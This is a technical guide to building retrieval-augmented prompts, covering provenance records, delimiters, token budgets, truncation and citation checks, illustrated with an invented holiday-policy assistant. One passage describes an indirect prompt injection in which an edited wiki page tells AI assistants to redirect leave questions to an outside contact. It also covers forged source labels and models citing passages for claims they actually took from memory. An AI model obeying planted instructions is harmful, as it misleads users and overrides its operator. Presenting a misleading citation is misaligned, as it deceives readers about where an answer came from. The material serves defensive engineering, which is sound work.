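# Assembling Retrieved Text into Model Prompts Without Losing Its Source or Giving It Authority

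## How retrieved text gets into a model's prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that an application looks up when someone asks a question. The application searches a collection, selects passages and sends them to the model with the question as one input, the prompt. The model itself does not change. AI Engineer's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a reference guide for people who build these systems, notes that an existing search service or an SQL database can supply the passages, so RAG does not depend on a particular search method. Organisations use RAG for material that was never in a model's training data, such as internal rules, and for material that changes too often to retrain the model each time.

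The assembler is the application code that joins these parts. It selects, orders, cuts and formats everything that goes to the model. It can attach the wrong source to a passage, drop a condition from it, or put it where the model treats it as an instruction from the company that runs the application.

In this invented example, a company offers its staff an assistant for questions about policy. The assistant draws on four sources, where a source means a document together with the party who controls it.

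| Source | What it is | Who controls the text | What it contains on carrying over holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Staff wiki | Anyone can edit it | A colleague's summary, with tips |
| B | Official handbook | The personnel department | Five days, permanent staff only |
| C | Archived memos | The personnel department, which no longer updates them | Ten days, from a year with a higher limit |
| D | Web page of the firm that supplies the holiday-booking software | The supplier | How to enter a carry-over request |

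An employee asks the assistant how many unused holiday days she can take into next year.

### The path of one request

Much of the work happens before the user asks a question. LangChain, the company behind an open-source library for building retrieval applications, describes indexing in four steps: load the documents, split them into chunks, convert each chunk into an embedding (a numeric vector that captures its meaning), and store the embeddings for search. A chunk is a passage that the indexing code cuts from a document so that the application can retrieve it on its own.

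Documents are split because of their length. Models read text in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request. LangChain indexes a sample of its own documentation that is more than 100,000 tokens long, too long for many models. Even when the text fits, models can struggle to find a fact in a very long input. Chunk sizes vary. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which describes a working system for regulatory filings, reports chunks of 500 to 800 tokens, while the experiments in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used chunks of 80 to 140.

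At this point the indexing code still has the exact origin of each chunk, and it can store a provenance record with the chunk that lists its source, version, position in the document, and level of trust. The regulatory system attaches the exhibit and the year of the case.

When the question arrives, the retriever turns it into a vector too and looks for the chunks whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The regulatory system adds keyword matching, then passes the candidates to a re-ranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders them. All of these steps score relevance, so unless someone has added a rule about sources, a wiki page phrased like the employee's question can rank above the handbook section that settles it.

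The assembler takes over from here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists its jobs as removing duplicates, covering the different aspects of the question, preferring recent or relevant sources, and bundling each passage with its source, address and date. The amount of text ranges from the two chunks of a LangChain tutorial to the 15,000 to 25,000 tokens that the regulatory system typically sends with each question. Each chunk that makes the cut becomes a block, meaning the chunk as it appears in the prompt, with a header that names its source and a mark that closes it. With the sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the handbook chunk would come out like this:

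```
[Doc 1] (Source: Staff handbook, Page: 41)
Permanent staff may carry over up to five unused days of holiday.
```

The bracketed label is a delimiter, text that marks where a passage begins or ends. This template closes a block with only a blank line. Because a delimiter is ordinary text, anyone who can edit the wiki can type the same characters into a page.

Chat models take their input as a list of messages, each with a role that labels who it comes from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists five roles: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for messages from whoever built the application, user for the person asking, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a search function. Elsewhere, "system" often covers the application's instructions. System and developer messages are privileged, meaning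 that models are trained to put their instructions above those of users and tools.

Retrieved text has no message role of its own, so it has to go inside a message of some other kind, and practice differs. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the instructions, the retrieved blocks and the question into a single string. LangChain's tutorial for a question-answering agent returns the passages in a tool message. OpenAI defines the user role as covering input from end users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a user label does not by itself establish that a user wrote the text.

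A chat template then turns the list of messages into the single token sequence the model reads. It marks the structure with special tokens, which are reserved token IDs that stand for things like the start of a system message or the end of a user's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like any other language model of its type. The guide compares two models that different teams fine-tuned from the same base model. Each expects different markers and performs drastically worse with the wrong ones. If a document contains the characters of such a marker, whether they can produce the real token depends on how the application encodes the text.

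So the model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the company's instructions, the colleague's tips from the wiki, the old memo, the supplier's page and the employee's question. It can tell them apart only by what is in that sequence.

### Provenance and authority

A boundary around a passage has to preserve the passage's provenance, which includes who wrote it, and its authority, meaning whether it can give the model instructions. AI Engineer, borrowing from a web standard, defines provenance as a record of where something came from and how it was transformed.

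Authority in this sense is different from reliability. The handbook is the best evidence in the collection on how many days the employee can carry over, but that doesn't give it authority to change how the assistant behaves. OpenAI assigns tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, whatever their quality. A passage gains authority only if an instruction from a higher level delegates it.

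Either property can fail while the other holds.

Suppose someone edits the wiki page on holidays to add a sentence asking AI assistants to send every question about leave to an outside contact. The retriever finds the page, the assembler correctly labels the block as wiki text, and the model gives the employee the contact and cites the wiki. The citation is accurate, but the model should not have followed the instruction. This is a successful indirect prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in content the model will read, hoping the model will obey it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can do this without direct access to the application, by planting text in data the application is likely to retrieve. They argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions.

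Retrieved text can mislead a model even when none of it is hostile. Suppose the assembler keeps passages in one list and their source names in another, and the retriever returns the wiki page twice, then the handbook section, then the memo. The assembler removes the duplicate passage but not its name, so the handbook section appears under the wiki's name and the memo under the handbook's. The model correctly treats all the passages as evidence, but its answer cites the handbook as allowing the employee to carry over ten days. She plans her winter around that limit, which came from the memo and which the company has since abolished.

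Software can handle the two properties in separate steps. The method in *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) first maps every token position in the model's context to the party that provided it. A policy that the operator can configure then gives each provider a level of authority. When the method finds that an instruction is guiding the model's current decision, it flags the instruction if the provider's level is below the minimum that the decision requires. A company could change the supplier's level of authority without changing the map.

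Text also does not gain authority from the tool or page that delivers it. A company may trust its own search tool, but a wiki page that the tool fetches still contains the words of whoever edited it. *PIPES* (2026), a proposal for securing what agents read, includes guidance for its checks toVidentify a passage's source by the most specific marker of origin available, rather than by the webpage, inbox or tool that delivered it. Nor should a passage gain authority by appearing inside a response that the agent was allowed to request. The guidance sensibly allows for ordinary writing, so a handbook's request to human readers, such as "submit the form by 1 December", is not a violation in itself. A passage becomes a problem when it purports to control the agent, impersonates another source, or supplies information that its source has no authority to supply.

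The assembler has to take a chunk's source from its own record of where it fetched the chunk, not from the chunk's description of itself. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish claimed provenance (the origin stated in the text itself), role-based provenance (the position of a message in the conversation) and authenticated provenance (an origin that someone establishes outside the text). They argue that if the same text could have come from either of two parties, no rule based only on the text can tell which one wrote it, so anyone able to write it gets any extra trust that the model gives to the more trusted party. A wiki page titled "Official handbook" should therefore still be recorded as a wiki page.

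Source labels matter even when the text contains no instructions. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, Kawada and Kellis found that cues about the source changed how readily a model adopted a proposed answer, separately from how likely the model already considered that answer. The trials used arithmetic, logic and science problems, so the size of the effect in an assistant like this one is unknown. But the finding is a reason to think that a memo labeled as the handbook misleads the model as well as the employee.

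### Three failures

**Lost provenance** occurs when a block reaches the model without its source, or with a wrong one. In one LangChain tutorial, the search function ends with a line that joins the text of the results and leaves out the rest of each record. The tutorial's collection consists of one author's blog posts, so the loss hardly matters there. In the policy assistant, the same line would run A, B, C and D together with nothing to tell them apart. LangChain's tutorial for the question-answering agent keeps a source line above each passage, and the two versions differ by only a few words of code. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stores the source document and position with every chunk, but its prompt template has slots only for the chunks and the question. That is reasonable in an experiment that compares ways of splitting documents. If a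 product copied the template and then asked for citations, the model would have to guess them.

Truncation removes tokens so that a prompt fits a limit. **Damaging truncation** removes text that determines the meaning of what remains. AI Engineer gives the example of a manual that lets administrators on paid plans export audit logs. If the words about paid plans are cut, an exact quotation of the remaining text gives that permission to administrators on every plan. Similarly, if the words "permanent staff" are cut from the handbook, a colleague on a fixed-term contract gets an answer that is faithful to the text in the prompt but wrong for him.

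A bad cut during indexing causes the same loss before any limit on the prompt applies. *A Systems-Level Analysis* checks for this by recording, for each chunk size, whether the correct answer survives the splitting and a filter that discards very short chunks, before retrieval begins. No retriever can find an answer lost at that stage. Conversations lose text as well. OpenAI states that ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model.

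Retrieved text gains undue authority most directly when the model reads it as a privileged message, because the passage then has the same standing as the company's own instructions. Sometimes the application causes this. An older version of LangChain's *Retrieval augmented generation (rag)* joined the retrieved passages without even a space between them and inserted the result into the system message, so any document retrieved from the collection would have reached the model under the operator's label. The newer agent tutorial improves on this by using a tool message and adding an instruction to treat the retrieved context as data only. However, LangChain warns that no prompt or delimiter strategy fully prevents indirect prompt injection, since the chunks and the system prompt share one context window.

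A careless join or a fixed cut-off can lose provenance or cause damaging truncation without any attacker. Misplaced authority requires a passage that reads like an instruction, which may come from an attacker or from an ordinary source. For example, the booking software supplier's page advises administrators, meaning human readers, to refer all questions about leave balances to its support desk. If that passage also reaches the model without its source line, an engineer who later wonders why the assistant keeps recommending a software firm's help desk can't trace the advice to D from the prompt alone. The engineer would need a log of which documents the application retrieved, and in which versions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends.

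## Keeping each chunk tied to its source

Any of the steps between the index and the prompt can drop a chunk's provenance, usually because a plain string is easier to handle than a record. The assembler can prevent this at every step by passing along whole records, with text and provenance in one object, and turning them into prompt text once, at the end.

### Where the record disappears

Source information is usually lost after the search. A vector database returns each chunk with its document ID, relevance score and other metadata, but the application then copies out only the text and joins the pieces into one string. *Data Lineage for AI Systems*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, ranks this as the most critical gap, because afterwards nobody can trace a sentence in the answer to a document, even with a complete log of the model call. If the source names are kept in a separate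 list, they can end up matched to the wrong passages, as in the earlier example of the mislabelled memo. Storing each chunk's text and source together in one object prevents that.

Merging chunks can also lose source information, in a way that is harder to notice. Indexing code often lets neighbouring chunks share a sentence or two, so that a rule at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. If the retriever returns both neighbours, the assembler may join them and print the shared text once. The merged passage then needs both chunk IDs and a new start and end position. If it keeps only the first chunk's ID, a citation for the second half can lead to the wrong page. The assembler should merge only chunks from the same version of the same document, and mark any gap between them. *MTRACE* (Bakkali and Mudet), a question-answering pipeline for French and English Wikipedia passages,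 merges the retrieved chunks of each article and puts the article's title and document ID in front. These identify the article, but a reader looking for a particular sentence still has to search for it.

Removing duplicates can change which source gets the credit. Suppose a colleague has pasted the company handbook's sentence about carrying over holiday into the wiki. Code that keeps the higher-ranked copy may keep the wiki's, and the official rule then reaches the model attributed to a page that anyone can edit. The assembler should print the sentence once, store both source IDs, and record which source supplied the printed words. If the copies are identical, it can choose the handbook as that source.

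Near-duplicates need more care. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) tests a method that groups sentences by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. Sentences with an overlap of 0.5 or more form a group, with a guard for negation. The method keeps the most relevant sentence of each group word for word and cites every member. Citing every member is right, but the threshold would be dangerous in the policy assistant. If the archived memo reads "Permanent staff may carry over up to ten unused days of holiday", it shares 11 of 13 distinct words with the handbook's sentence, an overlap of 0.85. The two sentences would merge, and a single figure would be cited to both documents. The guard wouldn't prevent this, because a changed number is not a negation. Code that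 removes duplicates from a collection of policies should compare numbers, dates and versions before comparing words.

### What compression does to citations

Some applications shorten the retrieved text before passing it to the model. If a second model rewrites five passages as one summary, no sentence of the summary has an obvious single source. Mody measured the effect by compressing the input to the same answering model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in several ways. The main comparison used 944 ambiguous factual questions from the ASQA dataset, each with five retrieved passages.

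Mody scored each citation twice, first against the text the answering model saw, which may be a summary, and then against the original passages behind that text. In both cases, precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow and contribute something to that support. Mody used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, to determine this. The results below are for a target of one quarter of the original text.

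| Method | Share of text actually kept | Precision against the text the model saw | Precision against the original passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Keeping the top-ranked passages | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Extracting sentences | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Extracting sentences and grouping near-duplicates | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Summarising (RECOMP) | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
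| Deleting tokens (LLMLingua-2) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The summariser scores best in one column and nearly worst in the other. In one of Mody's examples, the model answers that Virginia has 34 state parks and cites document 1, which contains that figure. But document 1 is a summary written by the compressor, and it doesn't link to anything a reader could look up. Mody uses the term "attribution laundering" for giving a claim credit because it agrees with text that another model generated at an intermediate step.

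The 0.12 figure probably doesn't measure the share of citations with real support. To trace a summary back, Mody's code ranked the original sentences by shared words, tested the top ten, and accepted only a sentence that supported the summary text by itself, so a summary that correctly combined two passages could fail. The code found at least one such sentence for about 41% of the summary text units. The same NLI model chose the original sentences and scored the citations, and no human checked its judgments. The gap looks more reliable. It persisted when Mody varied the threshold for accepting a sentence, and a different evaluator gave 0.78 against 0.13 on a sample of 100 ASQA questions. On a second dataset, of questions about research papers, the two scores were 0.55 and 0.06.

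LLMLingua-2 deletes tokens but leaves the surviving words unchanged, so software could in principle trace each one to its passage. Mody's integration didn't keep that mapping, and its citations scored as badly as the summariser's. Extraction kept its sentence IDs, and its precision stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every level of compression. But it also discarded evidence needed for the answers. The share of expected short answers that appeared in the output fell from 0.34 with the full text to 0.26 with a quarter of it, and to 0.15 at the tightest setting.

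An assembler that has to summarise can limit the damage by summarising each source separately, so that each summary has one source ID. Mody did not test this. The assembler should also store the IDs of all the chunks used in each summary, keep the originals, and check claims against them.

Another option is to use short versions only for searching. *MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for large collections of company documents in which a model writes up to three short records about each chunk, such as a fact or a requirement. Every record carries the permanent ID of its chunk. The system searches both records and chunks, then replaces each retrieved record with its chunk before passing the text to the answering model. On a sample of 100 questions, 86.5% of answers were correct when the model received the selected chunks, against 21% when it received only the records.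 Song and colleagues note that such records can omit the dates, exceptions and conditions an answer depends on. In the handbook, "permanent staff" is one such condition.

### The provenance record, field by field

The record below belongs to the handbook chunk. The identifiers and dates are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Value | Does the model see it? | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
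| Block ID | B2 | Yes | Lets the model cite the block |
| Title | Staff handbook | Yes | Names the document |
| Controller | Personnel department | Yes | Separates official text from a colleague's tips |
| Version and status | January 2026, in force | Yes | Separates the handbook from the archived memo |
| Position | Section 4.2, page 41, characters 18,204 to 18,269 | Section and page only | Lets a person or a program find the passage |
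| Changes to the text | None | Only if there are any | Warns that the assembler trimmed, merged or summarised the passage |
| Source ID and address | HB-2026-01, with an internal link | No | Identifies the exact document |
| Chunk IDs | HB-2026-01/0412 | No | A list, with several entries after a merge |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the chunk's text | No | Reveals later changes to the stored text |
| Trust level | Official | No | Feeds the application's own rules |
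| Retrieval details | Query, filters, rank, score, time | No | Lets an engineer reconstruct the search |

The model needs the fields that a person would want when weighing the passage. If a rule in force gives five days and an archived memo gives ten, the version and status let the model prefer the rule. The other fields would use up tokens, and an internal address in the prompt could appear in an answer.

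A relevance score belongs in the log too, rather than the prompt, although the sample header from tianpan.co includes one. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, and a model could easily mistake a score of 0.87 for a measure of reliability. Trust levels stay out of the prompt because code applies them. The assembler fills in the visible labels from the record, since a label in the chunk's own text could be forged.

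With those choices, the handbook chunk becomes this block:

```
[B2 | Staff handbook | Personnel department | January 2026, in force | Section 4.2, p. 41]
Permanent staff may carry over up to five unused days of holiday.
[End of B2]
```

The log should record each answer with the time, the blocks in its prompt and their source IDs. tianpan.co recommends an append-only table for this and warns that nobody can reconstruct the record afterwards. If the personnel department learns that the assistant has been quoting the old memo, it can use the log to find every answer whose prompt contained the memo, then give the affected employees the correct information before they book their winter holidays.

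### Block IDs and the citation check

The application should issue its own short block IDs. A model produces an ID token by token, so it is more likely to make a mistake when copying a long web address or database key. Short IDs also keep internal addresses out of the prompt, and code can find them in an answer with a simple pattern. The numbering should continue across turns of a conversation, because reusing an ID such as B2 would make earlier citations to it ambiguous.

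When the answer arrives, code extracts every cited ID and checks whether it matches a block in the prompt. Song and colleagues do this in MegaMem, which discards any cited document that was not in the evidence it sent. Discarding the ID leaves the claim in the answer with no citation and no warning. The application can ask the model to try again, mark the sentence as unsourced or withhold it, and should log the event in any case. For a valid ID, the application writes the title and link from its own record, so that readers don't follow a link the model made up.

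This check is exact and takes little compute, but it catches few kinds of mistakes. If the model cites the memo for the handbook's rule, the citation passes because the memo's ID is on the list. To catch that mistake, the application has to compare the claim with the text of the cited block.

### Structured document inputs

Some model providers accept retrieved passages as structured data, which saves the application from inventing a header format. Anthropic's *Search results*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, defines a block that must have a source, a title and content. The source can be a web address or any stable internal identifier, and the content is a list of text blocks. The handbook chunk would look like this:

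```json
{
  "type": "search_result",
  "source": "B2",
  "title": "Staff handbook, section 4.2 (January 2026, in force)",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Permanent staff may carry over up to five unused days of holiday."
    }
  ],
  "citations": {"enabled": true}
}
```

The application can send such a block in a tool result or directly in a user message. Citations are off by default, and every search result in a request must use the same citation setting. An application that requires pure JSON answers may get few citations or none. The format has no field for a version, a controller or a trust level, so the example puts the version in the title. For Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, AWS's *SearchResultBlock* has the same source, title and content fields.

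A citation also comes back as data. According to Anthropic's class reference for its Ruby library, it contains the source, the title, the cited text, the position of the search result in the request, and the range of text blocks it covers. An application can check all of these against its log. Because the range is given in text blocks, a citation can point to one rule instead of a whole long chunk if the assembler puts each rule in its own block.

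Cohere, another company that sells access to language models, has a parameter called `documents` for the same purpose. Each entry can be a plain string or an object with named fields. According to Cohere's guide to retrieval-augmented generation, the service puts both the field names and their values into the prompt, so fields meant only for the log have to stay out of the object. Cohere recommends including a few descriptive fields, such as a title, a snippet and a "last updated" date. Its citations give the start and end of a span in the answer, with the ID and contents of each supporting document.

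The ID in Cohere's format is optional, but setting it explicitly avoids confusing documents between requests. Without it, the service numbers the documents by their place in the list. If a re-ranker orders them differently for the next request, the same number refers to a different document, and an engineer comparing two logged answers may not notice.

Neither format can correct an error in a chunk's source record. If the assembler sends the memo under the handbook's title, the citation it gets back will be machine-readable but will name the wrong document.

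### Why a correct citation doesn't show where an answer came from

Suppose the assistant answers "five days" and cites B2. The employee opens the handbook and finds the rule. She now knows the answer is right, but not whether the model took it from the handbook. The model could have learned the figure in training and then cited a passage that happened to agree.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They picked a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false number throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number or both.

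The main test put 800 ASQA questions to each of six open models. The share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the remembered claims still carried a citation. The share of claims from memory also depends on the choice of false number. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

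Abbas and colleagues then tried the usual automatic check, in which an NLI model judges whether the passages support the claim. It did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from claims that came from the passages. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the claim passes the check.

That is a good account of ordinary use, but it doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the edited passages no longer contained the original number. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 remembered cases, so a plain text search would have caught every one. The NLI model missed the contradiction, which shows that support checkers can also overlook a changed number. If an assistant's answers depend on whether a number is "five" or "ten", code should also compare the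 figures in the answer with those in the cited block.

The risk is higher for facts the model already knows. When the same Qwen model could produce the number without any documents, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. Questions about a company's private holiday rules should therefore be safer than questions about statutory leave, which probably appeared often in the model's training data. When the model relies on memory, correcting the document may not change the answer.

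In the first version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, and some models read the original year from the title. Fixing this mistake roughly halved the measured rates. A model may likewise use an outdated year from the title in a block header instead of the correct year in the text below it.

There is no reliable way yet to tell from a single answer whether the model remembered a claim or took it from the documents. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the documents, which requires access to its token probabilities, and at most 45% of the claims they flagged were actually remembered. A developer can still run the substitution on a test copy of the collection by changing the handbook's five days to seven and checking whether the answer also changes to seven.

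### Recovering sources after the answer

An application can also generate an answer without citations and then look for its sources. In MegaMem, a second model call receives the finished answer and the same evidence, and returns the IDs of the documents that directly support a claim. This step can't change the answer. On a benchmark of 500 questions about company documents, the step cut the average number of reported documents from 5.00, the most the system allows, to 2.31.

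A shorter list is easier to check, but the share of reported documents that the benchmark judged invalid or unsupported fell only from 0.774 to 0.760, on 400 of the questions. The benchmark's published leader scored 0.470. If the step removed more than half the documents and the invalid share barely changed, it was probably removing good sources at nearly the same rate as bad ones. Most of the reported configurations were run only once, so the 0.014 difference could also be noise.

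*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra model call. For each sentence of an answer, it finds the most similar stretch of words in each input document, compares the meanings with embeddings, and assigns the sentence to the closest match. It attributes the remaining confidence to the model's own knowledge. The test covered answers from three models and only three types of source (the user's prompt, a web page and the model itself). *LMLineage* identified the right type for 79.4%, 72.3% and 65.7% of the sentences.

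Each of those figures comes from 63 to 70 Chinese sentences from the same ten cases. With samples this small, a standard 95% interval is about 0.68 to 0.88 for the best result and 0.54 to 0.76 for the worst. The intervals overlap, so these results can't establish that the method works better on one model's answers than on another's. The true uncertainty is larger, because sentences from one case resemble each other and a language model helped write the reference labels. In longer sessions, accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.63.

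In another small test, Hou and colleagues compared each answer sentence with every input sentence, and accuracy fell to between 0.41 and 0.57. A web page had thousands of sentences that could match and the user's prompt had two or three, so the page often won by chance. A long handbook could win over a short memo in the same way. The test doesn't show whether the software could tell the handbook from the memo, because the software only had to name a type of source. The handbook's sentence and the memo's differ by a single number, and a measure of similar meaning is poorly suited to telling them apart.

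## Fitting chunks into the token budget

A search usually returns more text than one prompt can hold, so the assembler must leave some out. The safer method is to calculate the available space first, then add whole blocks until no more fit. Joining everything and cutting the result at a fixed length is easiest, but the cut can remove the headers and closing marks that tie passages to their sources.

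### The budget formula

The space for retrieved text is whatever the other parts of the request leave over:

```
retrieval budget = context limit − output reserve − instructions − question − safety margin
```

The output reserve is needed because the answer shares the context window with the prompt. In vLLM, open-source software for serving models, the maximum length covers input and output tokens together, so documents that fill the window leave no room for an answer. The safety margin covers tokens that are easy to overlook, such as the chat template's special tokens and the separators between blocks.

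Suppose the policy assistant runs on a model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It reserves 1,024 for the answer and 400 as a margin, the company's instructions take 700, and the employee's question takes 150:

```
8,192 − 1,024 − 700 − 150 − 400 = 5,918 tokens
```

That is a small window by current standards. A University of New Mexico guide to language models gives a range of window sizes from a few thousand tokens to more than a million, and the formula is the same for all of them.

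In a longer conversation, the earlier messages occupy the same window, so the calculation must also subtract their tokens. If they take up 3,000 tokens, the retrieval budget falls to 2,918.

### What a cut does to a block

In this example each chunk takes 560 tokens, including its short closing mark, and each header takes another 40. If the assembler doesn't count the headers, it will calculate that ten chunks need 5,600 tokens and fit. With headers they need 6,000, which is 82 over the budget.

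| Method | Tokens sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the joined text from the right | 5,918 | The last block loses the end of its text and its closing mark |
| Cut the joined text from the left | 5,918 | The first block loses its 40-token header and 42 tokens of text |
| Add whole blocks only | 5,400 | Nine complete blocks reach the model, without the tenth |

Cutting from the left does more harm here. The first block usually holds the best match for the question, and it now begins mid-passage with no source. It also directly follows the company's instructions, with nothing to show where they end. If that block is the handbook section, the model can no longer cite it, and the missing 42 tokens may include the words "permanent staff". After a cut from the right, the last block runs straight into whatever comes next, which may be the employee's question.

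Packing whole blocks leaves 518 tokens unused, about 9% of the budget. Smaller chunks would waste less.

In *ADR-0006*, a design record for a retrieval library, Rizzo (2026) rejected cutting the joined text because the cut could fall inside a citation. Rizzo also rejected using a fixed number of chunks, since five chunks of 2,000 tokens would exceed the library's default budget of 8,000, while five of 50 would leave most of it unused. The library instead adds chunks in order of rank and counts the tokens needed to cite each one, including its source label and identifier.

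### Packing whole blocks

An assembler can follow these steps for every request:

1. Format the instructions and the question with the model's chat template, count the tokens, and subtract them, the output reserve and the margin from the context limit.
2. If the remainder is negative or too small for a single block, stop and return an error.
3. Format every candidate block with its header, closing mark and separator, and count it with the tokenizer of the model that will answer.
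4. Add whole blocks in order of rank while the total stays within the budget.
5. If an important block almost fits, shorten the text inside it, keep its header and closing mark, and mark the cut.
6. Log the ID, rank and token count of every block that was dropped or shortened.
7. Count the finished prompt once more before sending it.

The second step matters when an employee pastes a long document into her question. If the question is 7,000 tokens long, the formula gives −932. The application should tell her that her message is too long, because any automatic cut would remove part of what she wrote or part of the company's instructions.

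Even a positive budget can be too small to fit any block, as with 300 tokens here. A model that receives no documents may answer from memory, so the assistant should report that it couldn't consult them.

In the fourth step, the developer must decide what happens when a block doesn't fit. The code in a freeCodeCamp tutorial skips the block and tries the next one. This fills the space well but favours short chunks, so a long handbook section could lose its place to a short wiki tip that ranked below it. Shortening the handbook section may be better. Adding chunks in rank order can also give all nine places to one long document, unless the developer caps the number of chunks per source.

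A shortened block might look like this:

```
[B10 | Staff wiki | Any employee can edit | March 2026 | Holiday tips | shortened]
Check your balance before you ask your manager about carrying days over.
[The rest of this passage is omitted]
[End of B10]
```

When the assembler shortens a block to fit the token budget, it should cut between sentences and never separate a rule from its conditions. If the rule and its conditions don't both fit, the assembler should drop the block.

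The log lets an engineer tell a search failure from a packing failure. freeCodeCamp's demonstration asks the same question with two budgets. The search selects seven chunks both times, but only two fit in 250 tokens, while all seven fit in 1,200. An engineer who looked only at the search results would see the right chunks and wonder why the answer was incomplete, so the tutorial prints the included and skipped chunks.

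Rizzo argues that the model should be told about dropped chunks as well. The library returns the selected text along with the number and total size of the chunks it dropped. The policy assistant could use this to warn the employee that it has not read everything the search found.

### Errors in token estimates

Some assemblers estimate the token count by dividing the number of characters by four instead of running a tokenizer. This works fairly well for ordinary English. According to the University of New Mexico guide, a token is about three-quarters of an English word. If a word averages five letters and a space, a token covers about 4.5 characters, so dividing by four gives a count that is slightly too high. Rizzo's library uses this estimate, and Rizzo expects it to leave 10 to 20% of the budget unused. The design record lists the estimate's inaccuracy for code, JSON and some languages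 as an accepted limitation.

The estimate can be too low for those kinds of text. A chunk of 2,240 characters counts as 560 tokens under the rule, but it takes 747 if the tokenizer averages three characters per token on that text. Nine blocks with their headers then take about 7,080 tokens instead of 5,400, which exceeds the budget by about 1,160 tokens, more than the 400-token margin can absorb. In this example, the margin is enough only if the text averages at least 3.4 characters per token.

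Headers are hard to estimate too, since identifiers, dates and punctuation often need more tokens per character than prose does. freeCodeCamp's demonstration uses a character-based estimate for simplicity but advises using the model's tokenizer in production. Its code counts each formatted chunk but not the separator it later inserts between chunks, a small omission of the kind the safety margin is meant to cover.

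### When the server receives too much text

If the assembler sends more tokens than the model can take, some serving software returns an error, and some shortens the prompt to fit. Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* shows an example of the first case, in which a local model with a limit of 8,192 tokens rejected 8,860 tokens and the error message included both numbers.

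Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that removes documents. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for the company's Ruby library, lists two settings for the Responses API. The description below of how Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, behaves comes from FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a page of an online course.

| Software and setting | What happens | Is there an error? |
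|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, `disabled` (the default) | The request fails | Yes, a 400 error |
| OpenAI, `auto` | The service drops items from the beginning of the conversation | No |
| Cohere, `AUTO` | The service splits the documents, ranks the pieces and drops the least relevant documents | Only if the last few messages and one document still don't fit |
| vLLM, with `truncate_prompt_tokens` set | The server keeps that number of tokens and cuts from the left or right | No |
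| Ollama, according to FAUN.dev | The server drops the oldest messages but keeps system messages where it can | No, only a line in the debug log |

Truncating a prompt from the beginning may remove the system message, which normally comes first. A forum answer, *Does vLLM support token truncation?*, says that vLLM keeps the last tokens of the prompt and can only truncate from the left. The reference page lists both sides, so developers should check their installed version.

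Suppose the policy assistant's prompt is 7,868 tokens long and the server keeps only the last 7,168. The server drops the first 700 tokens, which are the company's instructions, including the rules to cite block IDs and to treat retrieved text as data. The documents and the question remain, so the model can still produce a fluent answer. The employee sees no warning, although the answer may lack citations.

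Cutting from the right can remove the question and the marker that opens the model's turn. Cutting from the middle is more likely to remove earlier messages or retrieved documents. OpenAI's `auto` setting used to cut from the middle, according to an earlier description quoted in *Documentation issues*, a post on the company's developer forum. An application that relied on that to protect its first message could now lose it.

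Another post on that forum, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, reports that `auto` cut any input above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, although the models accepted much more. This is one developer's report and may not apply elsewhere. Most services return the number of input tokens they processed, which an assembler can compare with its own count to detect such truncation.

According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default limit depends on the computer's graphics memory: 4,000 tokens for less than 24 GiB, 32,000 for 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 for more. An assistant could therefore work on a developer's workstation but lose messages on a machine with less graphics memory. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the formula leaves 1,822 for retrieval, enough for three blocks, but an assembler configured for 8,192 would still send nine.

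Cohere's method does less damage because it never drops the last few messages and chooses documents by relevance. But it could still keep the wiki page and drop the handbook. Splitting the documents again can also separate a rule from conditions that the assembler kept with it. It's better to pack the blocks in the application and let the server reject a prompt that is too long.

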